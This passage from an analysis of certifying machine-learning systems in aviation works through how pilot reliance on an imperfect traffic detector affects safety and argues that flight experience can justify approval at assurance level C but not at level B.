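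An imperfect assistant can make flying safer. Suppose pilots spot half of all conflicting aircraft in time, and a detector independently finds 80% of those they miss. Together they catch 90%. If the pilots start to rely on the detector and spot only 30% themselves, the total is still 86%. But if the detector finds only 40% of what the pilots miss, and the pilots spot only 10%, the total drops to 46%, which is less than the 50% they caught without a detector. Whether the assistant helps depends on how accurate it is and how much less carefully pilots watch for other aircraft when they use it. Regulators can measure both before they approve it.

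Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this standard would exclude almost every neural network in these studies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, is less strict, but concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

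The case for gradual approval is sound up to level C. If 1,000 aircraft carried a traffic detector and each flew 500 hours a year, they would accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for level C in about seven months. For this to count as evidence, operators would have to record every failure they can identify, the hours flown and the software version. Approval should require these records from the start, because the public record of SMART contains no count of bad recommendations and Amazon publishes no regular accident rate.

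Experience at level C does much less to justify approval at level B. The same 1,000 aircraft would need 60 years to accumulate 30 million hours, and the manufacturer would have changed the software long before then. Approval at level B would have to depend mainly on the design argument, and Luettig and colleagues found gaps in that argument even for a lamp. EASA's initial decision to accept no learned component at levels A and B is therefore reasonable, and a few successful years at level C would not justify reversing it.
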